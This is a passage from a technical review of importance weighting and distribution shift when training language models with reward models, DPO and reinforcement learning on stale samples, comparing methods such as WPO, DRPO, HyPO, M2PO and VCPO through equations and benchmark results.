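The weights don't seem to be responsible for the gain, because the win rate goes up and down without a trend as the exponent grows thirtyfold. More frequent refits also gave worse results, which is further evidence against the weights, since refitting more often should in theory track the policy better. The suggested explanation for the worse results is that each refit also resets PPO's estimate of expected scores, which then takes a while to become accurate again.

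Ackermann and colleagues defend the small exponent by saying that it roughly turns the weight into the geometric mean of the token ratios. Their chatbot answers have up to 106 tokens, and an exact geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.009 for one response of that length, or half that for a pair. The exponent they used is about five to nine times smaller. Length-normalised weights also barely move the target away from the old model. The proof that the weighted fit approaches the best reward model for the new policy applies only to an exponent of 1.

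They also ran the method for more rounds, with a single seed. The win rate rose from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so it was levelling off. These later rounds both moved the KL reference and refitted the reward model, so the results don't show which change helped.

### Weights in networks that fit every label

Larger weights would not necessarily have had a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, that number had no clear relation to the weighting. Models trained with different class weights gave the same label to 82% of the test images, about as often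 as models that differed only in their random starting points (78%).

This happens because a large network can classify every training example correctly. A model too simple to do this will get some examples wrong, and the weights influence which ones. If the network can get them all right, the weights no longer have this effect, though the network may still misclassify new examples.

The usual loss function makes the weights fade further. Reward models use the same kind of loss, in which the penalty for a correctly ordered pair with a large score gap m is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

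w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as making the gap 5.5 points smaller. Once the network orders every pair correctly, further training keeps stretching the gaps, and a fixed 5.5 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove for linear models that the final decision boundary is the same whatever the weights are. But training approaches that boundary very slowly, so the weights can still make a difference when it stops after a limited number of steps. If the model can't separate the data, the weights change the final result permanently.

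Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. If the penalty for a gap of m shrinks like 1/m instead of e^(−m), a weight of w acts like dividing the gap by w, which matters however large the gap becomes. On image datasets, their loss improved test accuracy by as much as 9% over the weighted standard loss. Stopping training early also helped with both losses, as Byrd and Lipton had already suggested.

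These experiments mostly changed how common each class was, whereas a new policy changes the inputs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project report, found hardly any benefit from weighting when the inputs changed in image data, though it notes that its dataset may have been unsuitable for the test.

For reward models, the length of training probably matters most. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. Aouad and colleagues train their reward models for a single pass, after which substantial weights should still have an effect. But OCRM's weights are too close to 1 to matter much even at the start of training. By the formula above, a weight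 of 1.0023 is equivalent to reducing the score gap by 0.0023.

### Adapting to new responses without labels

Reweighting uses the new model only to compute probabilities for the older models' text. The reward model can also learn from the new model's own unlabelled responses.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL, which trains one network both to predict the labels on the old pairs and to make its embeddings of old and new responses hard to tell apart. A small second network, the critic, estimates the *Wasserstein distance* between the two sets of embeddings, which is the optimal transport cost of turning one set into the other. The two networks are trained against each other, with the main network adjusting its embeddings to reduce this distance.

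The justification is a bound on how often the reward model orders new responses wrongly:

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) · distance between old and new

where K limits how quickly the score can change from one response to a similar one. No importance weights appear in it, so it remains meaningful when the two sets barely overlap.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer, using a model with about 2 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when the labelled text was clean and the test text was noisy. With ten labelled pairs from a safety dataset, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. In the hardest case, transfer from short argument fragments to full student essays, the rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.508 to 0.556,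 while a reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855.

None of these tests covers a move from an old policy to a new one, which carries an additional risk. Translating a question and its answers mostly preserves the answers' relative quality, so it makes sense to ignore the language. But a new policy may differ from the old one in ways that affect quality. If the new model invents citations and the old one never did, embeddings that hide which model wrote a response must also hide the invented citations, so the reward model can't penalise them.

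In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) take almost the opposite approach with a method called MetaRM. It alternates between preserving the preferences in the original pairs and making the reward model better at distinguishing the new model's responses from each other. They report that this improves the trained policy over repeated rounds. But the new responses have no preference labels, so a reward model that ranks two of them wrongly could become more confident in that ranking.

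A third option is to generate labels for the new responses automatically. Ackermann and colleagues compared OCRM with one such method, Reward Learning on Policy, which they implemented themselves because they found no public code. The method samples ten responses to a prompt from the current policy and groups them by meaning. If one group is large enough, it treats a response from that group as preferred to a response from another. In the summarisation test with Pythia 1B, the method had a win rate of 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across seeds. It beat PPO in only one of the four settings where they tried both.

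## Weighting old pairs in direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The best-known method for this is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in 2023. It takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. The drawback is that the policy learns only from existing responses, usually from an older or different model.

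### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. For any score r, the best policy has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But solving for r gives

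r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

and the last term is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the usual reward-model penalty becomes

loss = −ln σ( β · ln( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) − β · ln( π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x) ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The policy therefore doubles as a reward model, and a response's score is high if the policy has made it more likely than it was under the reference model.

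The old model wrote the response pairs and may also be the reference model in this loss. In the simplest case, the same model does both and training starts from it. But many developers train on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses come from a pool of models including GPT-4. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that the probabilities of such proprietary models are not available. Training a small open model on these pairs involves three distributions: the pool that wrote the responses, the reference model and the policy in training. Dividing by π_ref therefore gives a correct importance weight only if the reference model wrote the response.

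### Responses outside the data

The loss contains only the two responses in each pair. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as the old model did in the earlier example, but raters compared only A and B. They preferred B 69% of the time, which is odds of 2.25 to 1. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when B is 0.5 · 2.25 = 1.125 times as likely as A. Many policies satisfy this:

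| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.476 | 0.1 | lowest possible | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.9 | lowest possible | 1.77 |

The second policy answers with C 90% of the time, though no rater has seen C. The DPO loss is the same for both policies. In RLHF, the KL penalty would count against the second policy, because the penalty covers everything the policy writes.

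Training can drift towards policies like the second one. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that the gap between the two responses can widen in several ways, including when both become less likely but the rejected one falls further. The probability they lose then has to go to other texts.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the built-in penalty doesn't prevent this. If ρ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss, then near the start of training

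loss ≈ ln 2 − (β/2) · ρ + (β²/8) · ρ²

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the last term, which is squared, restrains it. If the pairs came from the current policy, the squared term would have the same gradient as the KL penalty. When the pairs come from the old model, the squared term restrains the policy only on the old model's responses. Once the policy has moved away, this term also lowers the probability of both responses in each pair.

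### What the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, state this as a theorem about coverage. They assume that the reference model generated the response pairs and that the learned scores have a small average squared error, ε, on its responses. They examine how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one.

- For DPO, the shortfall is at most proportional to C · √ε, where C is the largest ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) that *any* policy could have. This is *global coverage*: the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C.
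- For RLHF, the same bound holds with a smaller C, which covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

RLHF can work with less coverage than DPO because its KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can raise the average score by at most 2R. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β.

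DPO has no such limit. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, the reference model produces only two of three possible responses. A DPO policy can score both slightly too low and still meet the accuracy condition. Their probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the rest must go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

The contrast is less stark for real language models because softmax gives every text some probability. C is therefore finite in both cases, and its size matters. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, the limit on KL divergence for RLHF is 40 nats, and a policy at that limit can make a response e⁴⁰ times as likely as before. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL divergence still allows enormous ratios. The theorem explains why DPO is more exposed than RLHF, but it doesn't show that old pairs are good enough for either.

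The online samples in this result need no new human labels. Song and colleagues use this in HyPO, which adds a KL penalty, computed on the current policy's own unlabelled responses, to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% with Pythia 1.4B and from 44.4% to 50.5% with Pythia 2.8B. It also lowered the KL divergence from 45 to 27 nats with the smaller model and from 69 to 49 with the larger one. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the Llama 3 model they both started from had scored 8.10. HyPO also did worse than published results for PPO, so the missing penalty probably isn't DPO's only disadvantage.

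Whether moving probability to unseen responses is harmful depends on how well the model generalises. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the pairs covered only half of them. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In another simulation, 500 responses were independent of one another, and DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although nothing in the data showed whether those responses were good.

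Another remedy is *pessimism*, or treating uncertain scores as low. Barla and colleagues explain that pessimistic variants of DPO do well compared with any policy that the data cover, even if the data don't cover every policy. The earlier variants assume that the developer knows which model generated the pairs, or has a similar one. Barla and colleagues avoid this assumption by training several policies on separate parts of the data and giving each response roughly the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Their proof applies to small problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, but the method also improved on DPO with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

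Reweighting the pairs can't add the missing responses either.

### Weighting by the current model's probability

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. Suppose a developer sampled pairs from the current model and kept only those that already had a label in the old data. Each pair would turn up in proportion to π(a | x) · π(b | x). Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) therefore multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

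w(a) · w(b), with w(y) = π(y | x)

The weights change as the model trains, but each update treats them as constants, so the model can't reduce the loss simply by making the pairs unlikely.

Responses that the old model wrote more often take up more of the dataset, and WPO's formula doesn't divide by the old model's probability to correct for this. In the three-response example, with the new model's probabilities at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the shares are as follows.

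| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, unweighted | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Old data with WPO's weights | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| Old data with importance weights | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| New model | 20% | 30% | 50% |

WPO moves C's share less than a quarter of the way to the correct value. If the old model had given each response a third of the time, WPO's weights would have produced exactly the right shares. Ackermann and colleagues show that this holds generally, so WPO is a true correction only if the old model was uniform. No useful language model is uniform over texts, but Ackermann and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when the old model is unknown.

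In practice WPO moves further from the thought experiment. The probability of a whole response is tiny and varies enormously, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They also divide each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at that point. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the model there. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 0.68, so the likelier token counts as 1.18 and the other as 0.29. If 100 tokens are equally likely, each counts as 1, so a response isn't penalised where the model finds many continuations plausible. The resulting weight measures how typical a response is of the current model.

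Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, all written by other models. In AlpacaEval 2, an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below adjust for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, WPO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 20.6% | 24.4% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
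| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.36 | 7.37 | 8.10 | 8.14 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 61.9 | 61.8 | 71.6 | 70.2 |

The AlpacaEval gains are averages over five runs and clearly larger than the variation between runs. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, but Zhou and colleagues found that they can vary by 0.1 when GPT-4 grades the same answers again. When the judge compared answers directly, it favoured WPO over DPO 60% of the time for Mistral and 58% for Llama 3. The knowledge and reasoning tests show no benefit and some loss. The largest drop was in Llama 3's score on grade-school math problems, which was 75.1 with DPO and 66.7 with WPO when the training data also included the model's own responses.

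Ackermann and colleagues tested both methods with a gold reward model. WPO was ahead on summaries with Pythia 1B (47.0% against 43.7%), Qwen 2.5 1.5B (77.1% against 76.1%) and Pythia 6.9B (71.5% against 70.3%). It was behind on summaries with Pythia 2.8B (64.5% against 64.8%) and on chatbot answers with both Pythia 1B (10.9% against 12.4%) and Qwen (64.5% against 67.6%). Three wins in six comparisons don't support their claim of a consistent improvement, and only the Pythia 1B summary comparison used more than one random seed. The pairs in these tests came from the model that training started from, so they probably contained fewer texts that the policy was unlikely to produce than UltraFeedback does. WPO's weighting would then have less effect.

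### Weighting by the ratio to the old model

Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by an importance weight. To get this weight, they divide each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference model, then multiply the two ratios. If the reference model generated the pairs, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on newly labelled pairs from the current policy. The weights also correct the squared term, so that its gradient again matches the KL penalty's. They tested this on a problem with four possible actions. As β became small and the policy moved further from the reference model, the gradient of the unweighted term could point against that of the KL penalty, while the weighted term's gradient stayed closely aligned with it.

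To control the variance, they cap the product of the two ratios, though this doesn't stop weights from falling towards zero. (The published formula has "max" where a cap needs "min", but the intention is clear from the text.) The best cap they tried was e, or about 2.7, which gave a win rate of around 92% on summaries.

The average ratio did fall during training. Exact weights always average 1 over fresh responses from the old model, so a lower average on the training pairs means that the policy has shifted probability to texts outside the dataset. The weighted loss then no longer represents what the policy writes. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as useful because fewer pairs influence the updates as the weights shrink, which has much the same effect as stopping training early.

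Their experiments used Llama 3.2 3B. On summaries with a gold reward model and a weak penalty (β = 0.01), DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and didn't get worse. The earlier limit on ESS implies that, at that distance, it would take more than 10¹³ labels to reach an effective sample size of 1, so the weighted loss can't have been an accurate estimate of the loss on the policy's own pairs. Early stopping is a better explanation of this result, but it doesn't explain why, with a stronger penalty (β = 0.1), the weighted version moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still did better.

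The results on chatbot data were mixed:

| Method | Anthropic dialogues, win rate judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

χPO is one of the pessimistic variants. The gain of 2.9 points on the Anthropic dialogues is several times the variation between seeds. The other two gains over DPO are too small to mean much. With 805 instructions, a win rate of 6% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the MT-Bench difference is smaller than the variation that Zhou and colleagues found from regrading. The models in the last two columns also trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models, so the ratio to the reference model was not a true importance weight there.

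### Adding a preference model

Xu and colleagues also turn their doubly robust win-rate estimator into a training method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO). It chooses the policy with the highest estimated win rate over the old model, minus a KL penalty. Let ĝ(y, y′) be a preference model's estimate of the chance that raters prefer y to y′, and let z be 1 if they preferred a to b and 0 otherwise. A pair then contributes

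½ · average of [ ĝ(y, a) + ĝ(y, b) ] + ½ · ( w(a) − w(b) ) · ( z − ĝ(a, b) )

with y drawn from the current policy, and w(y) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The first term is the direct method, which, unlike the DPO loss, also covers responses that are not in the data. The second is the weighted correction from the real label. For example, if raters chose a although the preference model gave it a 30% chance, and the weights are 2 for a and 0.5 for b, the correction is ½ · 1.5 · 0.7 = 0.53. When the policy is still identical to the old model, both weights are 1 and the correction is zero.

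The weights appear separately instead of being multiplied together, so they are less extreme than those Nguyen and colleagues use. In Xu and colleagues' bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, the error in the old model's probabilities is multiplied by the error in the preference model, as in the estimator. The reward model's error counts in full in the corresponding bound for PPO, as does the reference model's error in the bound for DPO.

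The bound assumes that the weights stay below a constant, and in practice Xu and colleagues clip them. On long responses, DRPO may therefore mostly follow its preference model.

They compared the methods on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-4o as the judge. The reference model for the summaries had been fine-tuned on a filtered part of the data, so its probabilities didn't match those of the model that generated the pairs. On the summaries, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model clearly beat both PPO and DPO, and it won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. On the dialogues, the same version beat PPO 57% of the time but was about as good as DPO, and a version with a more flexible preference model did best. On AlpacaEval 2, the more flexible version roughly matched the DPO variants designed for noisy labels and beat the others.

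These results fit the theory, since DRPO gained most where the reference model was wrong, but they don't show how much the weighted correction contributed. PPO is the closest comparison because it used the same reward model as the Bradley–Terry version, but it also maximises a different quantity. Running DRPO without the second term would measure the correction's contribution directly.

### Correcting the distribution or ignoring unlikely text

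WPO's weights don't produce the right distribution, so its gains on AlpacaEval are hard to attribute to correcting the distribution. The weights do reduce the influence of text that the current model would be unlikely to write. Some of that text may be noise in training, such as answers in a style that a small model can't imitate.

Zhou and colleagues' own ablation, which weighted each pair by only one of its responses, points in this direction. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the preferred one alone was worse than plain DPO in most settings. If the gains came from matching the new model's distribution, both responses should matter. One explanation for the difference is that lowering the probability of a text the model would hardly ever write does little to improve its actual answers but can still disturb them, because all responses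 share the same parameters.

On-policy data is not always better, either. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, it worked better than off-policy data for Llama 3 but slightly worse for Mistral, whose own responses were weaker. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar exceptions and concludes that distribution shift is not the main factor in alignment.

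The distribution still matters in at least one case. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter. When each pair had ten comparisons, DPO raised the average reward. When the numbers of comparisons were unequal, DPO reversed one preference and lowered the average reward. Weights change how much each comparison counts, so they could cause or prevent such a failure. As with reward models, this happens only when the policy is too limited to fit all the preferences at once.

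An experiment could separate the two explanations by using pairs for which they imply different weights. Suppose the tokens of a response have a typical probability of 0.1 under the old model and 0.2 under the current one. WPO gives the response a low weight because it is still unlikely, but an importance weight would be high because the response has become more likely. If the typical probability instead fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the WPO weight would be high and the importance weight low.

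The developer would need pairs from a known old model, as well as a gold reward model to judge the results. One run would use importance weights and another would use WPO's weights, with both sets adjusted to have the same average and the same ESS. A third run would shuffle WPO's weights among the pairs, to check whether uneven weights help regardless of which pairs get the larger ones. If correcting the distribution helps, importance weights should give the best results, and their lead should grow when the old model is further from the new one.

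A cheaper test is to label fresh pairs from the current model and train on them so briefly that the model hardly changes. Every importance weight is then close to 1, and there is almost no shift to correct. If WPO still beats DPO, its gain must come from something other than correcting the shift.

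## Reusing stale samples during reinforcement learning

Samples also go stale during reinforcement learning, but over a shorter time. The policy generates new responses throughout training, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, but the policy may have changed by the time an update uses them. Researchers have tested importance weights far more often on these samples than on stored human labels, because automatic scoring costs little.

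The two problems are only partly alike, because weights change how much each response counts but not the score it received. With the judge from the three-response example, exact weights give an estimate of 0.58, but the new model's true approval rate is 0.71. A reward model fitted to model 1's pairs can make large scoring errors, while a program that checks whether a math answer equals 42 makes almost none, whichever model wrote the answer. The experiments in this section score math, coding and similar problems automatically, so they test the weights but not the scorer.

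### Where the delay comes from

Training usually involves two programs, a *sampler* that writes responses and a *trainer* that updates the policy. Lambert notes that if they take turns, one slow response can hold up the whole batch. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) mentions software tasks on which a single attempt can take more than 100 minutes. In *asynchronous training*, the two programs run at the same time, and the sampler uses an older copy of the policy. Developers often number the versions to limit how old that copy can be. The system described in *DORA* (2026) requires the version in training to be at most K versions ahead of the one that wrote the response.

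Responses can also be stale when the programs take turns. If the trainer splits a large batch of responses into several updates, only the first update uses fresh data.

### The clipped ratio

The usual algorithms are PPO and a variant, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). Both start from an *advantage* A, which measures how much better a response scored than expected. To compute it, GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

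For each token, the update tries to increase

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the current policy's probability of the token divided by the old policy's, and "clip" moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, go through the two cases. If A is positive, making the token more likely brings no further gain once ρ exceeds 1.2. If A is negative, making it less likely brings none once ρ is below 0.8. In either case the token drops out of the update.

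The clip only removes the incentive to move the policy further in the direction that the advantage favours. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 3 keeps its full weight, because the policy has made the token more likely and the update should reverse that. This differs from capping a weight in evaluation, where the cap applies regardless of the advantage.

According to Fakoor and colleagues, the fixed clipping range has to both stop the updates from moving the policy too far and limit the influence of data from older policies. On fresh data, the ratios start at 1 and clipping rarely has an effect. On stale data, many tokens are already outside the range before the update begins, so a range that suits fresh data may discard much of the useful information in stale data.

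Clipping the ratios works well when samples are moderately stale. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on grade-school math, splitting each batch into 32 updates. With clipped ratios, final accuracy was between 52% and 54%, about the same as with on-policy training (52.6%). Ignoring the staleness lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points. Using the ratios without clipping lowered it by 4.6 to 6.3 points, because a few tokens with extreme ratios distorted the updates.

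### Which model belongs in the denominator

Up to three policies are involved in an update: the one that wrote the response, the one from which the update measures its movement, and the one in training. In the original PPO the first two are the same. With a delayed sampler they differ, and the ratio splits into two factors:

π_current / π_sampler = ( π_current / π_reference ) · ( π_reference / π_sampler )

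The first factor measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the second corrects for the text having come from the sampler rather than the reference. *Decoupled* methods clip the first factor and use the second as an importance weight, usually with a cap. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.1, the reference gives it 0.3 and the current policy gives it 0.33. The first factor is 0.33/0.3 = 1.1, which is inside the clip range, and the second is 0.3/0.1 = 3.

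A trainer that leaves out the second factor uses only the 1.1. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) describes this as a common mistake in training software. In the extreme case, the trainer recomputes the "old" probabilities at the start of each batch and makes only one update per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1 for every token, so clipping never takes effect, however old the responses are.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) show how much this can matter in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and left the sampler at its initial weights for all 40 steps. On-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy. PPO using the policy at the start of each batch as its reference ended at 0%, while a method that clips the ratio between the current policy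 and the sampler's policy ended at 31.7%. The PPO runs also made four updates per batch instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. But a plain policy gradient with one update per batch and no correction ended at 0.2%, which suggests that the extra updates weren't the main problem.

### One ratio per token or per response

PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own probability ratio alone. This avoids the extreme weights that whole responses can get, but it biases the update.

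Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, prove that the bias need not change where training ends up. Their target is the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference. Instead of clipping, they subtract a cost from each token's advantage:

β · (sum of ln(π_current/π_reference) over this token and all later ones)

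With this penalty, the average update is zero only at the target policy, even if the samples come from a mixture of older policies. Individual updates may still point in a somewhat wrong direction before the policy reaches the target. The proof assumes coverage and a sufficiently flexible policy, and it doesn't automatically extend to the practical version, which limits the penalty and normalises the advantages within groups.

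The practical version beat GRPO in all seven off-policy comparisons, which used models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Its average score over eight math benchmarks was up to 2.58 points higher. In the ablations, per-token weights did better than no weights and better than whole-response weights, even though whole-response weights would make the estimate unbiased.

### Training on samples 256 updates old

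Zheng and colleagues tested much longer delays. They used each batch of responses once, 256 updates after generating it. The first 256 updates used data from the original model. GRPO became clearly worse. Without the clip, accuracy first rose well above that of clipped GRPO, sometimes matching on-policy training, and then collapsed. They concluded that stale samples still contain most of the useful information and that clipping discards too much of it. The clipped tokens tended to be those the model was least certain about, including words such as "First" and "Thus" that start or connect steps of an argument.

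Their method, M2PO, dates from October 2025 and replaces the fixed range with a limit on the whole batch. It computes

M₂ = average of (ln ρ)² over the tokens

and drops the tokens with the largest values until the average is at most 0.04. Like the clip, it applies only to tokens that the policy has already moved in the favoured direction. The square matters because positive and negative log-ratios would otherwise cancel. If one token's probability has doubled and another's has halved, the average of ln ρ is 0, but M₂ is 0.48.

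Zheng and colleagues say this constrains the second moment of the weights, though strictly it constrains the second moment of their logarithms. They connect the two with a bound. If every ratio lies between 1/R and R, the average of (ρ − 1)² is at most R² · M₂. With R = 2 and M₂ = 0.04 for all tokens, the bound is 0.16, so the per-token ESS share would be at least 1/1.16, or 86%.

Whole-response weights could still be useless. An M₂ of 0.04 corresponds to a typical log-ratio of 0.2, and with independent tokens at that spread, the ESS share for 200-token responses was 0.03%. M2PO therefore makes a biased update stable enough to be useful, but it doesn't make old samples statistically equivalent to new ones.

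The table shows average accuracy on eight math benchmarks, with the delay in brackets. GSPO clips the geometric mean of a response's token ratios.

| Model | GRPO (0) | GRPO (256) | GSPO (256) | M2PO (256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
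| Qwen 3 8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | – | 55.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | – | 52.6% |

M2PO roughly matched or exceeded on-policy GRPO on every model. On the largest model it dropped 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for GRPO at the same delay. Four other methods were tested only on the Llama model, and most broke down early.

These results don't show that stale data is harmless. The table has no M2PO run on fresh data, so M2PO's lead over on-policy GRPO may come from dropping fewer tokens, and M2PO might have scored higher if trained on fresh data. Zheng and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, chosen using the benchmarks themselves, which inflates every method's score and can hide a later decline.

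### Letting the effective sample size control the update

Other methods measure ESS in each batch and adjust the training to it. Huang and colleagues, in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that when the sampler was 10 steps behind, ESS collapsed first. The KL divergence then shot up and accuracy fell. Their method, VCPO, multiplies the learning rate by

√( ESS share of this batch / ESS share in on-policy training )

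so if the share falls from 0.9 to 0.225, the policy moves half as far. It also subtracts a baseline from the rewards, chosen to minimise the variance of the weighted update. Training remained stable with samples up to 128 steps old. On a long task with tool use, VCPO matched the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105, but with a delay of only two steps.

Fakoor and colleagues compute ESS from token ratios and use it in place of the clip range. If the ESS share is e, their method caps every weight at e and adds a KL penalty towards the sampler's policy with strength 1 − e. When the policies are identical, e is 1 and the update matches GRPO's. The clearest gain came when the sampler ran at lower numerical precision than the trainer. GRPO fell below the untrained model on all five benchmarks, while the ESS-based method stayed above it. However, that mismatch was between the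 sampling and training programs, and no sample was stale.

Li and colleagues looked for the point where importance weighting stops working. They used the same Countdown setup with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, weighted each token by its ratio and capped the weights at 2. They measured the KL divergence between the trained model and one trained on-policy, and compared it with the divergence between two independent on-policy runs (the "noise floor").

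The per-token effective sample size (ESS) share fell below one half at step 11, just as the model's divergence began to rise above the noise floor. By step 30, the divergence was 152 times the noise floor. The model ended with 0.5% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training. If the log-ratios had been normally distributed, the ESS share would not have fallen below one half until step 14, but a few tokens with unusually large ratios made it fall sooner.

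The decline accelerates because the gap between sampler and trainer biases the update, which widens the gap further. Li and colleagues break this loop by copying the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever ESS falls below one half. Combined with a clip against the sampler's policy and a correction for numerical differences, this rule gave 51.9% accuracy, and each run needed only one copy in 40 steps. Adding the same rule to plain importance weighting reduced the final divergence from 115 to 2.6 times the noise floor, although one of the three runs still collapsed.

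The match at step 11 comes from one model and one task, so it does not establish one half as a general threshold. It is also for single tokens. A share of one half means that the average squared ratio is 2 per token. If tokens are independent, the share for a 10-token response is then 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. VCPO uses whole-response weights, so its ESS is on a different scale. Li's documentation gives the same warning level, 0.3, whichever kind of weight the developer chooses.

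ESS can also fail to detect a collapse. Without the copying rule, two of the three runs of Li and colleagues' full method fell below the original model's accuracy and produced answers of about 26 tokens. KL divergence measured on the old model's text stayed at the noise floor. The change showed up only in the new model's own responses, where about 90% of the divergence came from tokens that the original model had given a probability below 0.1%.

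### Negative updates on abandoned responses

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went further still, making 1,024 updates on each large batch, so the average sample was about 500 updates old. They saw the same dilemma as Zheng and colleagues. With the standard range of 0.8 to 1.2, accuracy stopped improving early. With a range of 0 to 5, it rose quickly but later collapsed.

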